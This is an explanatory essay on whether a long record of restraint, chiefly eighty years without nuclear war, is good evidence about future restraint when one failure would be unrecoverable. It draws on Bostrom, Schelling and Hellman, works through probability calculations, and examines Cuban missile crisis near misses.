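# Does a Good Record of Restraint Matter When One Failure Cannot Be Undone?

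## The argument and the terms it uses

Restraint here means choosing not to build, use or spread a dangerous technology when one could. States, scientists and companies have sometimes done this. For example, governments have fought many wars since 1945 without using nuclear weapons, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded some of his colleagues not to publish early work on nuclear fission. A defection occurs when one actor breaks a restraint that others keep, whether on purpose, by accident or in good faith.

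Some writers on catastrophic risk think a long run of restraint is a poor reason for confidence, because a technology might be so destructive, and so easy to get, that a single defection would do irreparable damage. The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesizes that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger, and he illustrates this with an imagined nuclear weapon that almost anyone could make. Other writers have made similar arguments about engineered microbes and artificial intelligence.

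Without reference to any particular technology, the argument has four premises:

1. One act with the technology can cause a failure from which civilization cannot recover.
2. Many actors are able to commit that act.
3. At least one of them would commit it.
4. Nobody could detect the attempt and stop it in time.

If all four hold, a record in which nearly everyone has held back nearly all the time gives little assurance about the future.

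The last two premises correspond closely to what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition" of the present world order. States cannot watch their territory closely enough to prevent every illegal act, no mechanism reliably settles the gravest disputes between them, and human motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. The third premise can also hold without malice. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people share the same goals but each decides alone whether a step, such as publishing a weapon design, is wise. One mistaken judgement is enough for the step to happen, and a mistake becomes more likely as more people make the judgement.

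Dropping a premise changes the problem a good deal. If only two governments hold the technology, the question is how they behave, and their history is quite informative about that. If the police can reliably catch every attempt, the world does not depend on restraint.

### How bad the failure has to be

An unrecoverable failure is one that leaves civilization unable to return to where it was, or to learn and try again. Extinction is the clearest case. A collapse whose survivors could never rebuild would also qualify, as would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

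Bostrom sets a lower threshold for his main hypothesis. By civilizational devastation he means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Neither has happened in modern times. The First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War together killed less than 7.5 per cent of the world's people. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and most of the recovery came within a few years.

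He sets the lower bar because he wants to know when a danger would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance, and he thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent disasters well short of extinction. That seems right as a point about policy, but the lower bar weakens the first premise, because a devastated civilization might rebuild. The Black Death killed more than 15 per cent of Europe's people, and Europe recovered. So showing a risk of devastation does not by itself show a risk of unrecoverable failure, and some of the arithmetic below applies in full only to unrecoverable failure.

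### Evidence and stakes

People who debate the conclusion often conflate two claims. The first is that past success is weak evidence that the next trial will succeed. The second is that even a high success rate, known for certain, is not high enough when one failure cannot be undone.

The claim about stakes uses simple arithmetic. A trial is any occasion on which somebody could defect, such as a crisis or a year in which a laboratory holds a dangerous sample, and *p* is the chance that a trial ends in failure. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 99 per cent reliability over 100 trials, that is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

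| Reliability per trial | No failure in 10 trials | No failure in 100 trials | No failure in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A civilization with a 99 per cent chance of getting through each trial has slightly less than an even chance of getting through 69 of them, though that reliability would count as excellent in most human affairs. To have a 99 per cent chance of getting through 100 trials, its failure rate per trial can be no more than about one in 10,000.

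That calculation treats *p* as known. The claim about evidence starts instead with a clean record and an unknown *p*. Suppose 100 trials have passed without a failure. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, this would happen about three times in 100,000, so the record all but rules out a rate that high. If the rate were 1 per cent, it would happen 37 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.1 per cent, 90 per cent of the time. The record therefore favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about 2.5 to 1. Yet the chance of getting through the *next* 100 trials without a failure is 37 per cent at the higher of those rates and 90 per cent at the lower. A clean record can rule out very high failure rates, but it cannot reliably distinguish between the lower rates that matter.

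All of this assumes that future trials resemble past ones. A new technology, or a new set of people holding an old one, may have a different *p*. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) gives the 2008 financial crash as an example. Economists had called the stable decades before it "the great moderation", but financial firms were growing more dependent on one another during those years, so the stability misled those who relied on it.

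More data can weaken the claim about evidence, but only a lower *p* or fewer trials can address the claim about stakes.

### Why averages stop working

Suppose a shipping firm loses about one cargo in every hundred voyages. It insures against these losses and keeps sailing, and its captains may learn something from each wreck. Its total loss is the sum of the losses on each voyage, so the average loss per voyage is nearly all it needs to know. Now suppose instead that the first lost ship bankrupts the firm. Ninety-nine good voyages no longer offset one bad one, because the firm must survive every voyage to stay in business. Its survival is a product in which each voyage counts as one if the ship returns and zero if it is lost, so a single loss makes the whole product zero.

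Insurers and probability theorists call this kind of loss ruin, and Taleb and colleagues build their account of precaution on it. They describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a line that a process cannot cross back over, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and cannot keep playing. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits harm that is local and recoverable but fails for ruin, because waiting for evidence means waiting for the event itself.

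They then claim too much. They say that anyone who keeps running a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1, and that any genuine risk of ruin should therefore be treated as if it were inevitable. That is true of a fixed risk that recurs without end, but not of a risk that shrinks quickly enough. If *p* starts at 1 per cent and halves with every trial, the chance of never failing, however long the series runs, is about 98 per cent. They also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, so that any probability above zero outweighs any benefit. But then two policies that each carry some chance of ruin are equally bad, even if one chance is a thousand times the other, and doing nothing may carry some chance as well. The product formula can rank the two policies without using infinities.

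### Many actors, and whether they act independently

The same formula applies to many people at one time as well as to one person at many times. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) considers *E* actors who each have the means to end civilization. He assumes that each has the same yearly chance *P* of using it, for any reason from hatred to ineptitude. The chance that civilization lasts *y* years is then (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by *E* times *P*. With two actors (he counts the leaders of the United States and Russia), a median of 1,000 years requires a yearly chance per leader of no more than 0.00035, or about one in 2,900. Doubling the number of actors with the same *P* halves the median survival time.

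*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates the risk from a much larger group. About 180,000 people wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of making a plague that ended civilization, civilization's median survival time would be 3.8 years. The paper also addresses the objection that making such a plague would take money and staff as well as knowledge. It repeats the calculation for 2,755 capable entities, and the median rises to 251 years.

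These figures illustrate how sensitive the result is, but they are not forecasts. Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure. Sotos says that the number of people engineering organisms is far smaller than the number of authors, and nobody has yet described the civilization-ending technique in his model.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. If each of 100 trials has a 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance of no failure is the familiar 37 per cent when the trials are independent, 99 per cent when they all succeed or all fail together, and zero when exactly one of them must fail.

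Connections of several kinds are likely in practice, and they push in different directions:

- Uncertainty about a rate that all the trials share raises the chance of coming through. If *p* is equally likely to be 0 or 2 per cent for everyone, it still averages 1 per cent, but the chance of 100 clean trials is about 57 per cent.
- Differences between actors lower it. If 99 actors are harmless and one is certain to act, the average is again 1 per cent and the chance of survival is zero. Sotos makes this point about anyone who acquires the technology specifically in order to use it.
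- One act can prompt others. Bostrom expects that after a first attack the idea would be on everybody's mind and more people would try it. This matters a great deal where devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks on separate cities, and not at all where the first act is enough.
- People learn from fright. A near failure, an event that goes part of the way to disaster and stops, may lead everyone to take more care, which lowers *p* in later trials. Sotos leaves near failures out of his model.

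The last of these is probably the most important for anyone who wants to rely on the record, because it is the main way a long history of restraint could make the future safer as well as provide evidence that it is safe.

### The weakest link

A public good benefits people whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists usually assume that the amount available is the sum of what each person contributes, but Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules are possible. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many teams look for a cure and one finds it. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest counts, as with a chain in which each person is responsible for one link. Restraint over a technology that meets the first premise is a weakest-link good, because if one government fails to keep its laboratories secure,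 it makes no difference that the other 192 did.

Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short of the ideal amount by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under best-shot, although weakest-link goods might seem the hardest to provide. Under a sum, a person who shirks can count on others to cover for him, but under the weakest-link rule nobody can make up for his shortfall, so it is in his own interest to do his part. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, with people contributing in turn, and found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule.

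This does support trusting restraint, at least among governments that want to survive. It does little against the third premise, because the incentive works only on people who value the good. Someone in the apocalyptic residual wants the chain to break, and a careless technician may not know that the chain depends on him.

### The case for the record

The opposing view is that a record of restraint is evidence about human institutions, while the premises set against it are mostly conjecture about technologies nobody has built. Bostrom grants that no human civilization appears to have destroyed itself with its own inventions, except perhaps some local populations, and he attributes this record to luck. The record alone cannot show whether luck or wisdom produced it, but some of the institutions behind it can be examined. Bostrom partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts for the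 fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. He also cites the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, as a case in which the world solved a global problem.

He also says that he regards his hypothesis as an open question, adding only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The product rule also applies to the argument's own premises. If each of the four is 70 per cent likely for some future technology, independently of the rest, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent. The true figure could well be higher, since a technology cheap enough for many people to use is probably also hard to watch, and so the premises tend to be true together. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that a one-in-four chance of losing civilization is no comfort, provided the 70 per cent has some basis.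 It may have none for a technology that nobody has invented, and the dispute then has to move to particular cases, where one can ask what a weapon costs, who could make it and whether anyone would notice.

The record is also better evidence about some premises than others. It is good evidence about the third premise for the kind of actor that has had the choice, mostly governments with heavy industry and populations to lose. It is much weaker evidence about what thousands of private individuals would do with the same power, because very few of them have ever had it. People who didn't build a weapon because it was too difficult were not exercising restraint, so the years they went without one should not count as part of the record.

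## C. P. Snow's 1960 prediction and what decades without nuclear war can show

The British novelist and former government official C. P. Snow made an early and very confident forecast that nuclear restraint would fail in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address to American scientists in late 1960 that the journal *Science* published early the next year. He thought governments could limit nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and accept some risk to their security. If they did not, he predicted, other countries would join the arms race, China and several more would have a stock of bombs within six years, and within "at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off". He called the first course a finite risk and the second a certainty.

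Snow judged that a dozen or more states could arm themselves in about six years, because physicists knew from their own work that plutonium is fairly easy to make. He also claimed, with what he called the certainty of "statistical truth", that if enough states made enough weapons, some would explode by accident, folly or madness. He based this claim on the number of chances for an explosion, whatever the motives.

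Many scientists were nearly as gloomy as Snow. The philosopher Bertrand Russell reprinted several of their appeals in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). One was a petition with 9,235 signatures that the chemist Linus Pauling took to the United Nations in January 1958. Its signers warned that if nuclear weapons spread beyond the three powers that then had them, some irresponsible leader would be much more likely to start a nuclear war. In a 1955 statement, a group of Nobel laureates wrote that no warring nation in extreme danger would deny itself any weapon science could supply.

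Snow's statistical argument is sound as a claim about the long run, provided that the yearly risk stays the same, but it does not establish when an explosion would happen. The yearly risk has to be about 37 per cent for an explosion to be 99 per cent likely within ten years. A yearly risk of 10 per cent gives only about a two-in-three chance. Snow stated no rate and gave no reason to think it was as high as 37 per cent.

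Snow's forecast also depended on governments reaching no agreement on tests, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. But the treaty is weak evidence that the world took the safer course, since France and China went on testing in the atmosphere, the signatories went on testing underground, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s.

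Snow was also wrong about how fast the weapons would spread. China tested a bomb in 1964, as he expected, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today. He had assumed that every state able to build a bomb would build one.

### Schelling's reply

Forty-five years later, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) remarked in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that Snow's certainty had "compounded more than four times" with no nuclear war. Schelling was recalling a front-page *New York Times* report, and his version of the prediction is stronger than Snow's. In Schelling's version, thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Snow had written only that bombs would go off, which would include an accident at an air base. Neither a nuclear war nor an accidental nuclear explosion happened.

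Schelling called the record a stunning achievement or, failing that, stunning good fortune. His explanation was that people had come to see every nuclear weapon, however small, as different in kind from other weapons. In 1953 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, complained of this "taboo" and wanted to remove it, and President Eisenhower approved a policy that treated nuclear weapons as no less available than other munitions. But in 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used the atom against another for "19 peril-filled years", and that to do so now would be a political decision of the highest order. Schelling took this to mean that the years of non-use had become an investment, which any leader who used the weapon would throw away.

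His best evidence is a list of wars in which a nuclear state fought a non-nuclear opponent and did not use its nuclear weapons. The list includes the American wars in Korea and Vietnam, Israel's war of 1973, Britain's in the Falklands, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, which ended in defeat after heavy losses. These cases are only partial evidence against the Nobel laureates' claim of 1955, because most of them did not threaten the nuclear state's survival. Israel's war of 1973 probably came closest to doing so.

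If Schelling is right, the yearly risk has fallen as the years without nuclear war have accumulated, whereas Snow's argument requires it to stay the same.

### How much 80 clean years rule out

*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 as the only nuclear war that has occurred. That is still true in October 2026, and Russia has not used a nuclear weapon since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The record without nuclear war therefore covers 80 complete years, from 1946 to 2025. The table shows how likely such a record would be at several constant yearly risks, and what each risk would mean for the next century.

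| Yearly risk of wartime use | Chance of 80 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

The record is very strong evidence against anything like Snow's rate. At 37 per cent a year, the chance of 80 clean years would be about one in ten million billion. Even at 10 per cent a year, it would be only about one in 4,600. This evidence took time to build up, however. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of no nuclear explosion in the ten years after Snow's address would have been about 35 per cent, so in 1970 he could still have attributed the clean record to luck.

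The same reasoning applies to more recent forecasts. Scouras reports that in 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on an American or European city at 20 per cent a year. No such attack has happened. At that rate, the chance of getting through the 18 years from 2008 to 2025 without one would have been less than 2 per cent.

At lower rates the record is about as uninformative as the imagined run of 100 clean trials. It favours a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only about two to one, although the chance of nuclear war in the next century differs greatly between those rates. In 2017 Robert Steward wrote in *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence* that the data cannot distinguish a nuclear war that should happen once in 100 years from one that should happen once in 10,000. This slightly overstates the point, because the record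 favours the rarer event by 2.2 to 1, but that is still weak evidence.

Waiting for more data is not practical. For the record to favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by 20 to 1, the world would have to go 331 years without a nuclear war, from 1945 to 2276. If the true annual risk were 1 per cent, the chance of that happening would be less than 4 per cent.

An upper limit on the risk is easier to get. Statisticians often ask which rates would have produced a record this clean at least 5 per cent of the time. The highest such rate solves the equation

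(1 − *p*)^80 = 0.05

which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80), or about 3.7 per cent a year. A rough shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean trials, and 3/80 is 3.75 per cent. This does not mean that the risk is 95 per cent likely to be below 3.7 per cent. It means that if the risk were any higher, a record like this one would turn up less than one time in 20. A limit of 3.7 per cent isn't very reassuring either, since a risk that high would make nuclear use within a century about 98 per cent likely.

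### Estimating the risk for next year

An upper limit is not an estimate. To get one, we need to know how plausible each rate seemed before the record began, which statisticians call a prior. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. After 80 clean years, each rate *p* keeps a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)^80, the chance that it would have produced the record. For the weights to sum to one, they must be multiplied by 81, and the average rate is then

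∫ *p* · 81(1 − *p*)^80 d*p* = 1/82

with the integral running from 0 to 1. That is about 1.2 per cent for the next year. The general form, known as the rule of succession, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* failures in *n* trials. It amounts to adding two imaginary years to the real ones, one with a nuclear war and one without.

Nobody has to accept Laplace's starting point, and it is an odd one here, because it implies that in 1945 the chance of a nuclear war in the following year was 50 per cent. Other priors also work like imaginary earlier records, which the real 80 years then join:

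| Imaginary earlier record | Estimated yearly risk at the start | Estimated yearly risk after 80 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 war in 2 years (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 war in 10 years | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10 wars in 100 years | 10% | 5.6% |
| 1 war in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.09% |

Someone who began with a loosely held estimate of 10 per cent ends up near Laplace's figure, while someone who held the same estimate firmly still thinks the risk is above 5 per cent. Eighty years without nuclear war barely change the estimate of someone who began at 0.1 per cent. The record can lower a high estimate to roughly 1 per cent, but whether one puts the risk at 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent depends mostly on what one believed beforehand or on other kinds of evidence.

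This may be part of why specialists disagree so much. Scouras describes a 2005 survey in which the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 respondents for the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years. Answers ran from 0 to 100 per cent, though all the respondents had the same 60-year record to look at. Only 18 people chose the most common range, 1 to 9 per cent. By 2015 no such attack had happened, so the respondents who had answered 100 per cent were wrong, but the record could not show which of the other answers was right.

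The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Steward counts crises in which nuclear war was a credible danger, and finds three: Cuba in 1962, the Middle East in 1973, and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. If each had a 10 per cent chance of becoming a nuclear war, there would still have been a 73 per cent chance that none of them did. Laplace's rule after three crises without nuclear war gives a 20 per cent chance that the next one ends in nuclear war. With three crises in 80 years, that works out at about 0.75 per cent a year, which is not very different from 1.2 per cent a year.

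Starting the count in 1946 is also a choice, and a convenient one, because it leaves out the only year in which anyone used the weapon. With 1945 included, there is one failure in 81 years, and the rule gives 2/83, or 2.4 per cent. There are good reasons to exclude 1945, since only one state had the bomb then, nobody could retaliate, and no tradition of non-use existed. But accepting those reasons means accepting that a record from one set of conditions may not apply to another.

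### Does restraint strengthen itself?

Laplace's rule assumes a fixed risk that people gradually learn about, whereas Schelling thought the risk itself was falling. The record of decades without nuclear war is not enough to tell which view is correct.

Restraint that strengthens itself can be modelled with an urn that starts with one white ball and one black ball. Each year someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour, and a white ball stands for a year without nuclear use. After 80 white draws the urn holds 81 white balls and one black, so the chance of drawing black next is 1 in 82, the same as Laplace's figure. In the urn, each quiet year makes the next one safer, much as in Schelling's account. Laplace's model assumes a fixed but unknown risk, yet it gives any sequence of draws the same probability as the urn does. The record alone therefore cannot show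 whether restraint strengthens itself, and finding out requires examining how leaders made their decisions, as Schelling did.

Both models give better long-run odds than a known, constant risk of 1.2 per cent a year. The chance of another century without nuclear use is 81/181, or 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent at a constant 1.2 per cent. For another 1,000 years it is about 7 per cent, compared with roughly five in a million. The chance still falls towards zero over time, because the risk in the urn model shrinks too slowly to prevent that.

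In the urn model, a breach is a black draw, which adds a second black ball and roughly doubles the risk afterwards. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, or Nixon in Vietnam, and answered that we do not know. Fresh horror might have strengthened the taboo, or the weapons might have come to look like effective military tools, especially against an enemy who had none.

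### Whether the record applies to other technologies

Every estimate so far uses past years of nuclear restraint to predict future nuclear restraint. Using those years to predict restraint with a different technology is harder to justify. Statisticians call this a reference-class problem. A rate measured in one group of cases applies to a new case only if the new case belongs in the group. Nuclear weapons are expensive and require scarce material, and only a few governments have held them, so a cheap weapon that thousands of people could make may not belong in the group.

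The number of actors also matters, as it did in Sotos's calculations. Counting each nuclear-armed state from the year after it acquired the weapon gives roughly 500 state-years without wartime use. Laplace's rule then puts the risk at about 0.2 per cent per state per year. If 1,000 actors held an equally destructive weapon, and each had that same risk of using it, the chance that at least one would do so within a year would be about 86 per cent. If the true rate is 20 times lower, at 0.01 per cent, which fits the record very well, the chance is still nearly 10 per cent a year. So the nuclear record would be little reassurance about such a weapon, even if all the restraint behind it carried over.

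A clean record is also harder to interpret if the new technology could kill everyone. An extinction would leave nobody to observe the broken record, so anyone alive to check would see a clean one, whatever the risk had been. This matters less for nuclear weapons. Scouras thinks there is no credible scenario in which a nuclear war kills everyone, although it might kill billions and set civilization back centuries.

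The main reply is that states have learned habits and built institutions they can use again. Schelling gave several examples of limits that people recognized without a signed agreement. As far as he knew, Eisenhower never proposed using gas as Supreme Commander in Europe during the Second World War. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb airbases in China, and Chinese aircraft on their way to attack touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips to keep to the rules. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet spent heavily on conventional aircraft that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Few people in the 1950s expected the Soviet leadership to share the Western inhibition, but its conduct in Afghanistan suggests that it did.

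Governments also learned practical lessons. Schelling says that the United States did not appreciate until 1961 how carefully it had to guard warheads against theft, accident and unauthorized use. A state that acquires a dangerous technology now can start with that knowledge. Some people also deliberately protected the tradition of not using nuclear weapons. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill with radiation while doing less damage to buildings, argued that it would blur the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Russell expected habits to grow in a similar way, and thought that after a few generations without war, war would seem as absurd as duelling.

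This is a good reply as far as governments go. The habits lower the risk per actor, so a new technology might start out safer than nuclear weapons did in 1945. But the habits depend partly on a clear line, and a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. The line is harder to draw for work on a dangerous microbe, which may look like vaccine research until late in the process. Schelling was also unsure that the tradition would bind new nuclear states strongly. North Korea, one of the states he worried about, tested a bomb in 2006 and has not used one in war, though that is a short record.

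He was even less sure about terrorists. He hoped that any group able to build a nuclear bomb would need many skilled scientists and machinists, who would work in seclusion for months with little to discuss except what the bomb was for. After weeks of argument, he hoped, they would decide that keeping it gave them more influence than setting it off. This reasoning would not apply to someone who could build such a weapon alone, because there would be no colleagues to argue with.

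## The Cuban missile crisis and the evidence in near failures

A count of years without nuclear war gives 1962 the same weight as any quiet year, although far more could have gone wrong in 1962. A near failure may carry information that the count omits. It is harder to say whether that information should raise or lower confidence in future restraint, because the same event can show both how easily things go wrong and how reliably somebody stops them.

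The crisis began on 16 October 1962, when President Kennedy saw aerial photographs of missile bases that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Norris (2012), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates that the United States had about 26,400 nuclear weapons at the time and the Soviet Union about 3,300. He thinks neither leader intended to start a nuclear war. But others could have started one, and much of the danger came from officers who had access to a nuclear weapon and knew little about what was happening elsewhere.

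### The torpedo on submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines left for Cuba on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October American destroyers surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades to make it surface. Its captain could not reach Moscow by radio, the temperature on board was above 45°C, and men were fainting.

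The most alarming account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board. It appears in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo while the submarine was still under water, and shouted that the war might already have started above them. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. When a conference in Havana drew wide attention to the story in 2002, the Archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

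Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the story differently in an interview that the National Security Archive (2022) describes. In his version, B-59 had already surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and guns firing, and Savitsky, on the conning tower, thought he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

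Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, and he spoke about that night at a Moscow conference in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he confirms the low flights, the gunfire and the blinding lights. He says a captain could have dived by instinct and then assumed he was at war. But he never says Savitsky called for the nuclear torpedo, and he leaves out his own part. He had some reason to be discreet, since he regarded press reports of the incident as an attack on the Soviet armed forces.

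Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, report that the other submarine commanders do not believe Savitsky gave such an order. They also report that the captain of B-130 had his torpedoes prepared in order to impress the political officer. A security officer warned him that nobody could arm the nuclear torpedo without permission from headquarters, and the captain told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing it, because the submarine would blow up with it. Orlov thought that an accident was a bigger danger than a deliberate launch.

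### The warheads in Cuba

American officials also did not know that the Soviet Union had brought 98 tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba for use on the battlefield. According to the National Security Archive (2013), 80 were for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for rockets and six for bombers. In photographs from 25 October, American analysts saw a rocket launcher that could fire nuclear warheads, but they discounted the possibility that any such warheads were on the island. They mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defences.

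This ignorance mattered because Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, was shocked to hear about the tactical warheads at a conference in Havana in 1992. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, the engineer Martin Hellman quotes McNamara's later judgement that Soviet forces would almost surely have used nuclear weapons against an invasion.

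Historians still dispute whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to use tactical nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported from the conference that the decision lay solely with the Soviet commander there, General Issa Pliyev. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said that the defence minister gave commanders permission orally, in case the Americans landed. But the minister never signed the written order his staff had drafted, and some historians conclude that Pliyev never had the authority. Norris writes that Khrushchev did delegate it but withdrew it after Kennedy's speech of 22 October. On 27 October Moscow sent Pliyev a cable forbidding any use of tactical nuclear weapons without its order. The Archive takes the cable as indirect evidence that commanders had expected to use them, though it also shows that Moscow was trying to keep control. The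 long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow, but the Archive is confident that the commanders could physically launch the tactical weapons.

Two other incidents on 27 October involved American U-2 spy planes. One lost its way over the Arctic and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters that went to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The two groups of fighters never met. A Soviet missile shot down the other U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the missile site if this happened, but Kennedy decided against it.

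Sotos counted only two actors for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. On 27 October 1962, more people than that might have fired a nuclear weapon, and some of them thought war had begun or was about to. A launch by any of them could have been a defection in good faith.

Participants gave very different odds. Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen quoted him as putting the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100, and the Treasury Secretary, Douglas Dillon, said that he and his colleagues saw no real risk of one. Part of the gap may exist because Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, and a war over Cuba need not have become nuclear. Hellman adds that estimates from the time need revising, because nobody in Washington knew about the torpedoes or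 the tactical warheads. Kennedy's fear may also have made him more careful, which would have lowered the real odds.

### Counting how close each year came

Hellman treats each year since 1955, when both sides had thousands of warheads, as a coin toss in which heads means a nuclear war. When he wrote, the coin had come up tails 66 times. That gives little information by itself, so he also looks at how the coin fell each time. If it had always dropped straight onto tails, this would suggest it was heavily weighted towards peace. But in 1962 it teetered on its edge, which he thinks is evidence of a higher risk.

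To quantify this, he borrows a method that engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They list the sequences of events that could end in disaster, called accident chains, and estimate the probability of each step given the steps before it. Multiplying the yearly rate of the first event by the probabilities of the later steps gives the yearly risk from that chain.

Hellman's example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It had no fatal crashes until July 2000, so on its record alone it looked safer than any other airliner. The crash happened in four steps: a tyre burst on runway debris, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. So the fleet had already gone through the first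 two steps many times. Analysts could have estimated the chance of the last two from fires on other aircraft, and Hellman thinks the result might well have led to Concorde being grounded before the crash.

For nuclear war, estimates for the later steps have to come from guesses, war games and analogies. Hellman suggests a 25 per cent chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. He uses similar reasoning for a 1999 confrontation in Kosovo, where a British general refused an American general's order that he thought could start a war with Russia. Hellman roughly estimates a 50 per cent chance that the British general would have agreed, since one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. Both estimates rest on very small samples. The B-59 figure also depends on which version of events is right, because in Ketov's account the order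 stopped at a blocked stairway.

His overall estimate is simpler. He puts the risk of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year and claims only that this is right to within a factor of about three, which gives a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. He thinks 10 per cent is too high, given 66 years without nuclear war, and 0.1 per cent is too low, so 1 per cent is the nearest power of ten. Across that range, a child born today with a life expectancy of 85 years would have a 25 to 92 per cent chance of seeing a nuclear war in their lifetime.

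The argument depends mostly on the lower limit. If crises like Cuba happen once in 66 years, there would be about 15 in 1,000 years, and Hellman thinks at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war. That depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, starts with 21.3 per cent, halfway between Bundy's estimate and the middle of Kennedy's range, then lowers it to 11.5 per cent because the crisis ended peacefully. The table applies Hellman's rate of one crisis in 66 years to each estimate and treats Kennedy's odds as odds of nuclear war.

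| Source of estimate | Chance that one crisis becomes nuclear war | Yearly risk from such crises | Chance of nuclear war in 15 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, upper figure | 50% | 0.76% | more than 99.9% |
| Kennedy, lower figure | 33% | 0.51% | 99.8% |
| Lundgren | 11.5% | 0.17% | 84% |
| Bundy | 1% | 0.015% | 14% |

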